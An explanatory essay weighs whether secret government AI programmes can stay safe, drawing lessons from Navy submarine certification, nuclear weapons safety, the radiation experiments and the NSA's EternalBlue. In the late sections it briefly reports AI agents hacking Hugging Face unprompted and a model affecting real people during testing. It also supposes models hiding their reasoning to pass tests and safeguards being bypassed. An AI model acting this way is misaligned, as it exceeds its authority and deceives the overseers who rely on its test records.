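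Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. They can then reintroduce bills that lapse, and they will control committee hearings and subpoenas. Maria Cantwell, who is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, published principles in October that give the federal government a role in testing AI, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

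The new majority will probably find it easier to obtain the framework than to replace it. Trump can veto a bill, and overriding him takes two-thirds of both houses. A committee can subpoena the seven-page framework without his signature, but enforcing a subpoena can be slow. The House waited two years for the testimony it demanded in 2019 from Don McGahn, Trump's former White House counsel. The majority might get the framework faster by refusing to fund the review until the committees have read it.

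### Can secret oversight work without the public?

Defenders of confidential oversight argue that agencies are more candid when their secrets are safe, and that overseers can examine details nobody could responsibly publish. Walton's restrictions on the NSA are good evidence for this. A committee could similarly read the logs of a model that chose a wrong target and have the agency fix the model without showing an enemy how to fool it.

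Leaks also give a misleading sample, because the public hears about exposed failures but seldom about problems that an inspector or a judge corrected out of public view. The phone records case therefore cannot show how often secret oversight fails.

Wyden's case shows how little an overseer can do alone. He had seen the evidence and had a vote, but he could not explain to voters or most colleagues why they should care. The Constitution would have protected him from prosecution for revealing the programme on the Senate floor, but the Senate could have punished him, and he might have lost his access to classified information. The House voted 250 to 153 to renew Section 215 in 2011, but in 2015, after the public had learned what the section had allowed, it voted 338 to 88 to end the bulk collection.

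Publicity also lets outside experts learn from a failure while the lesson is still useful. On August 26, 2026, about six weeks after OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report. The same day, METR and Redwood Research published their own analysis of about 1,300 records of the agents' activity. By contrast, the public did not learn about the NSA's misuse of its alert list until September 2013, more than four and a half years after the government told the court about it.

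## Safety practice inside secret programmes

Secret programmes are not always less safe than open ones. Much of the US Navy's submarine technology is classified, but its submarine safety programme is among the most admired in engineering. Other secret programmes left known dangers in place for years or hid injuries from the people they had harmed.

### How the Navy certifies submarines

On April 10, 1963, USS Thresher sank during a deep test dive in the Atlantic, killing all 129 people on board. The head of Navy ship design described the probable causes to Congress in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (2003). A pipe joint failed and seawater flooded the engine room. Spray shorted out electrical equipment, which shut down the reactor, and ice then blocked the system that should have emptied the ballast tanks.

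During the submarine Thresher's last stay in the shipyard, workers tested 145 of its roughly 3,000 brazed joints, as many as they could without delaying the ship. About 14 per cent were substandard, which would mean more than 400 substandard joints across the whole submarine.

The Navy created its Submarine Safety Program, SUBSAFE, two months after the sinking. It covers only what keeps water out and what brings a flooding submarine back to the surface. Certification works like this:

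1. The Navy writes safety requirements into its contracts for design, materials, construction and testing.
2. Workers sign a record of each relevant weld, part and test. If a record is missing, the Navy will not certify the work, however well somebody did it.
3. Auditors inspect a sample of the records and the installed equipment.
4. Before sea trials, the programme manager presents the evidence in front of a technical authority and the safety office. Any of the three can stop the process until someone resolves a problem.
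5. The Navy reviews the submarine again after the trials, before allowing unrestricted operations.

The programme manager is responsible for cost and schedule, but the technical authority sets the standards and approves any exceptions. The safety office audits everyone, including contractors and headquarters. All three are part of the Navy, so this is not external evaluation. However, the programme manager, who is under pressure to deliver a submarine on time, cannot waive the rules alone.

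Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat, or one every three years. At that rate it would have lost about 21 more since 1963, but it has lost only USS Scorpion, in 1968, which did not have SUBSAFE certification. NAVSEA, the command that builds and maintains the Navy's ships, says no certified submarine has been lost at sea. SUBSAFE probably does not explain all of the improvement, because many of the earlier submarines were much more primitive.

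The programme has also had lapses. In September 1985, after two decades of success, the Navy set up the independent safety office to strengthen compliance. The office's audits found discrepancies, and a number of SUBSAFE components failed. A senior review group then found an "unacceptable level of complacency" and staff who had begun to treat requirements as goals. The work had not become more secret, so secrecy does not explain the decline.

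A worse failure went unnoticed for about 30 years. According to the Department of Justice, the metallurgy director at a Tacoma foundry that made steel castings for submarine hulls falsified test results for more than 200 batches. The signed records that SUBSAFE relies on looked fine. The fraud came to light in 2017, when a metallurgist training to replace her noticed suspicious results.

The Navy can discuss many of these problems publicly without revealing how quietly a submarine runs. The Department of War Inspector General's *Evaluation of the U.S. Navy's Submarine Safety Quality Assurance Maintenance* (2026) names three submarines and reports that a 2023 audit found one of them, USS New Hampshire, below SUBSAFE standards. The crew corrected all six deficiencies. The evaluators found the Navy's oversight effective, although they read only four maintenance files themselves and none from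 USS Oregon, which had gone to sea with its records on board.

Openness does not guarantee safety either. NASA ran the space shuttle in full public view and lost two crews. Six weeks before the shuttle Columbia broke up, NASA's *NNBE Interim Report* (2002), from a joint study with the Navy, suggested that the agency consider the Navy's practice of checking compliance independently of programme managers.

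### The bombs at Goldsboro

On January 24, 1961, a B-52 bomber broke up near Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs of about four megatons each. One bomb's parachute opened, and the weapon went through most of its arming sequence as it fell, but a switch in the "safe" position prevented a nuclear explosion. The other bomb hit the ground without its parachute. The impact turned its switch to "armed" but also broke the electrical contacts, according to the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014). The same type of switch had failed in other incidents.

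The public knew about the crash, but a 1969 assessment of how close it had come to catastrophe became public only in 2013 (KVPR, 2013). In it, Parker Jones, a safety supervisor at Sandia National Laboratories, which engineers the non-nuclear parts of US nuclear weapons, wrote that one "low voltage switch" had prevented a major disaster.

Secrecy also kept accident reports from some of the people who designed the weapons. In a 1959 study, Sandia asked the Pentagon to report all accidents to the Atomic Energy Commission, which oversaw the weapons laboratories. Bob Peurifoy, who became Sandia's director of weapon development in 1973, later said he had been unaware of many accidents because he had no access to the information.

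By then Sandia's engineers had a solution. They put a "strong link" in the weapon, a barrier that stops electricity from reaching the detonators until it receives a signal that an accident is very unlikely to produce. They also added a "weak link", a vital part designed to fail in a fire before the strong link does, leaving the weapon inoperable.

The Pentagon had also adopted stricter standards in 1968. Designers had often promised that the chance of an accidental detonation was one in a million, without saying whether they meant each weapon or the whole stockpile. If they meant each of 10,000 weapons, the chance of at least one detonation was about 1 per cent:

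**1 − (1 − 0.000001)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.01**

The new standard allowed at most a one-in-a-billion chance of an unintended nuclear detonation over each warhead's lifetime in normal conditions, and a one-in-a-million chance in each accident.

### Sixteen years to fix a known hazard

Older bombs and missiles did not meet the new standard. *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001), a history by a former Sandia safety manager, describes the campaign to fix or retire them. Some of Sandia's leaders objected in 1974 that asking for changes would suggest the laboratory had been imperfect. That November, Sandia vice president Glenn Fowler wrote to the Atomic Energy Commission anyway. He recommended changes to 11 types of air-delivered weapon and asked officials to limit their use on alert to missions "absolutely required for national security reasons".

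Officials mostly responded by commissioning studies. Sandia's engineers displayed burned circuit boards to show that charred insulation could conduct electricity, and by 1990 they had briefed about 5,000 people. Meanwhile, in September 1980, a B-52 carrying nuclear weapons caught fire in North Dakota. The wind blew the flames away from the weapons. If it had not, the director of another weapons laboratory later told a closed Senate hearing, the result could have been worse than Chernobyl.

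The campaign succeeded after it reached people outside the usual chain of command. Senator John Glenn heard a briefing during a visit to Sandia in April 1989 and offered to raise the matter with the Energy Secretary. In May 1990 the Washington Post revealed that the Pentagon was keeping missiles with outdated warheads on alert bombers despite the laboratories' concerns. The next month, Defense Secretary Dick Cheney ordered the missiles off those bombers. He made the order permanent in December, 16 years after Fowler's letter.

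Secrecy was only one cause of the delay. The officials who resisted had clearances and had often seen the evidence. They worried about cost and readiness for war. The end of the Cold War made it easier to give up the missiles in 1990. But secrecy protected the officials from voters and most members of Congress, who might have objected sooner. Stevens credits persistence, luck and "a leak to the media".

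Stevens wrote a less sensitive version of the campaign's history so that more specialists could read it, but the Department of Energy raised its classification, according to the National Security Archive (2022). The Archive requested the history in 2014 and published it, with deletions, in 2022.

### Radiation experiments and the fear of lawsuits

Between 1945 and 1947, doctors working for the US atomic programme injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium. They wanted to learn how the body excretes it, so that they could protect workers who handled it. They did not expect the patients to benefit.

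President Clinton set up an advisory committee in 1994 to investigate this and other government radiation research. Its chapter *The AEC's Reaction* describes how an official recommended in late 1946 that a report on two of the injections be declassified. Two months later another official blocked its release and warned of "a devastating lawsuit". In a 1947 memo, quoted in Deseret News' *Fear of suits, bad publicity fueled secrecy* (1994), the Atomic Energy Commission told staff to classify documents that referred to human experiments and might "result in legal suits".

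In this case, legal pressure led officials to make something secret, but the government was already running the research, and officials used classification to protect it from the people it had harmed. The case suggests that an agency might use secrecy to hide harm caused by a model it already had, but it does not show that companies facing lawsuits will move their work to government. Today's classification order forbids officials to classify information to hide violations of law or avoid embarrassment, but a formal rule may not prevent this. According to the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments' *ACHRE Report*, officials kept citing public relations as a reason for secrecy into the early 1970s, even though presidential orders had limited classification to national security since 1951.

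The Atomic Energy Commission adopted good rules in secret. In 1947 its general manager required that experiments offer patients a reasonable hope of benefit and that patients give written informed consent. Few researchers seem to have received the rules. Officials also used them to decide which earlier experiments to declassify, so the studies that had treated patients worst stayed secret.

The committee accepted that some secrecy was justified, but found that agencies often kept too few records for people to learn later what had happened to them. It concluded that the radiation probably did less damage than the secrecy and later dishonesty, according to AIP's *Panel Releases Report on Human Radiation Experiments* (1995). In 1996 the government agreed to pay $4.8 million in compensation for the injection of 12 people with plutonium or uranium. Secrecy had delayed the compensation by about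 50 years, and most of the 12 had died by then.

### A stolen NSA tool

EternalBlue was an NSA hacking tool that exploited a flaw in Windows file sharing. Former officials told the Washington Post that the agency used it for more than five years without telling Microsoft, and that it produced very valuable intelligence. After learning that someone had stolen the tool, the NSA reportedly warned Microsoft, which released a fix on March 14, 2017. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue a month later.

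On May 12, attackers used the exploit to spread WannaCry, a program that locked people's files and demanded payment. It infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, and hospitals in England cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments. The United States and Britain blamed North Korea. The fix had been available for 59 days, so computer owners who had not installed it share some responsibility. But they would have had years longer to protect their computers if the NSA had reported the flaw when it found it.

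The US government decides which flaws to report through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. It published the current rules in November 2017, six months after WannaCry:

1. An agency that finds a flaw unknown to the public submits it to a secretariat at the NSA.
2. Other agencies have five working days to say whether they have an interest in it.
3. They weigh its value for spying and police work against the danger to the public, companies and foreign relations.
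4. If they cannot agree, a board that includes the Treasury, the Commerce Department, the CIA and the Pentagon votes. An agency that loses can appeal to the White House.
5. The government normally tells the manufacturer within seven working days of deciding to disclose. It reconsiders any flaw it keeps at least once a year.

Agencies with civilian duties can therefore argue for disclosure, but nobody represents the people who use the software. An agency can also keep a flaw out of the process if it promised a seller or foreign partner not to share it. The government said it disclosed 39 flaws in 2023 but not how many it kept secret, so outsiders cannot tell what share it disclosed.

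### Why some secret programmes stay safe

The programmes differ in four ways that seem to have affected safety:

| Programme | Was a safety authority independent of the mission? | Was failure obvious? | Did accident reports reach people who could fix the problem? | Could outsiders learn of the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submarines | Yes, inside the Navy | Yes, a submarine sank | Yes | Yes, the crew had families |
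| Nuclear weapons | For new designs, but not for weapons already in service | Crashes were, but near-detonations were not | Often not | Only in part |
| Radiation experiments | No | No, injuries could take years to appear | Rarely | Not for decades |
| NSA hacking tools | Partly, since other agencies have a vote | Only after the theft | Microsoft heard about the flaw late | Yes, once attackers used the tool |

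Four cases are too few to show which condition matters most, and a secret programme that never had a serious accident may never become known. The nuclear weapons case does allow a comparison between new and old weapons. According to Eric Schlosser's book *Command and Control*, new bombs and warheads could not enter the stockpile without Peurifoy's signature, and he refused to approve any that lacked the safety devices. He had no such power over older weapons. By early 1990, just over half of the stockpile had the devices, but dangerous old weapons were still on alert. The engineers and the secrecy were the same for both, so Peurifoy's power to withhold approval probably explains much of the difference.

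A Pentagon contract for a classified model could give similar power to an official who did not answer to the unit using the model. That official could block the model's use until the testers had resolved a problem, and could take it out of service later.

The Navy's methods are harder to copy where they depend on physical evidence. Engineers can test whether a weld is strong enough, but nobody has an equally good test of whether a model is honest. A model that recommends a slightly worse list of targets may leave no sign that anything went wrong. A model that hides its reasoning could also produce clean test records, much as the metallurgist in Tacoma did.

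### What would happen to AI safety norms

AI companies now share a good deal of safety information by publishing it, partly because some laws require them to. Much of this work could continue on classified networks, but with a smaller audience:

| Practice | What cleared staff could keep doing | What would probably stop |
|---|---|---|
| System cards | Describe each version's abilities and test results | Researchers and competitors checking the claims |
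| Risk reports | Write a full report with no redactions for cleared reviewers | Public disagreement, such as METR's with Anthropic |
| Incident reports | Warn other agencies and contractors that need to know | Warnings to everyone else with a similar model |
| Safety frameworks | Follow common rules, which could themselves be public | Outsiders noticing when an agency ignores them |

Common safety frameworks would probably survive a move into classified programmes better than other safety practices. A rule that testers must check whether a model tries to get around human control reveals nothing about a military operation. An agency could explain its rules for AI while keeping its operations secret, just as the Navy taught NASA how it certifies submarines without revealing their designs.

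System cards and risk reports could become more candid, because the writers would not worry about helping competitors. But companies write good public reports partly to protect their reputations. If only an agency and its contractor read a report, and both want the model in service, neither gains much by looking for problems. Embedded assessors with clearances could help if they were free to report problems outside the programme.

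Secrecy would harm incident reporting most, because many people who could use a warning have no clearance, including engineers at rival companies and perhaps most of the safety staff at the company that built the model. An agency could remove the operational details and send the developer a short description of the fault. But it might prefer to stay silent, so disclosure would have to be mandatory. If the agency found a way to make a popular commercial model ignore its safeguards, it could use that method against the model's foreign users, as the NSA used EternalBlue against foreign users of Windows. The existing disclosure process was designed for flaws in ordinary software, and it is unclear whether it would cover a model's tendency to deceive or disobey.

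### Fewer users, but other dangers

Closed deployment has a safety advantage because criminals cannot ask a classified model to write malicious code or help make a biological weapon. An agency can vet every user, log every request and withdraw access immediately, which a developer cannot do after publishing a model's weights. For a capability that could kill many people and has few legitimate uses, that advantage may outweigh everything the public would lose. It shrinks if an open-weight model with similar abilities appears a few months later, or if someone steals the classified model.

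Keeping the public out does not stop a model from pursuing goals its operators did not intend. OpenAI's experimental model hacked Hugging Face without any member of the public telling it to. Mythos 5 also affected real people and organisations while a government institute was testing it. The risk might be greater at an agency, which could connect a model to weapons or surveillance systems and turn off some of its usual safeguards.

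Cleared users can also abuse the systems they have access to. In 2013 the NSA's inspector general told the Senate about 12 confirmed cases over the previous decade in which staff had deliberately misused the agency's surveillance systems. Several had spied on partners or former partners, and some cases came to light only because the employee confessed. Twelve known cases are few among tens of thousands of staff, but these employees had to choose their targets and read the results themselves, whereas one official with a capable model could search the private lives of thousands of people in an afternoon.
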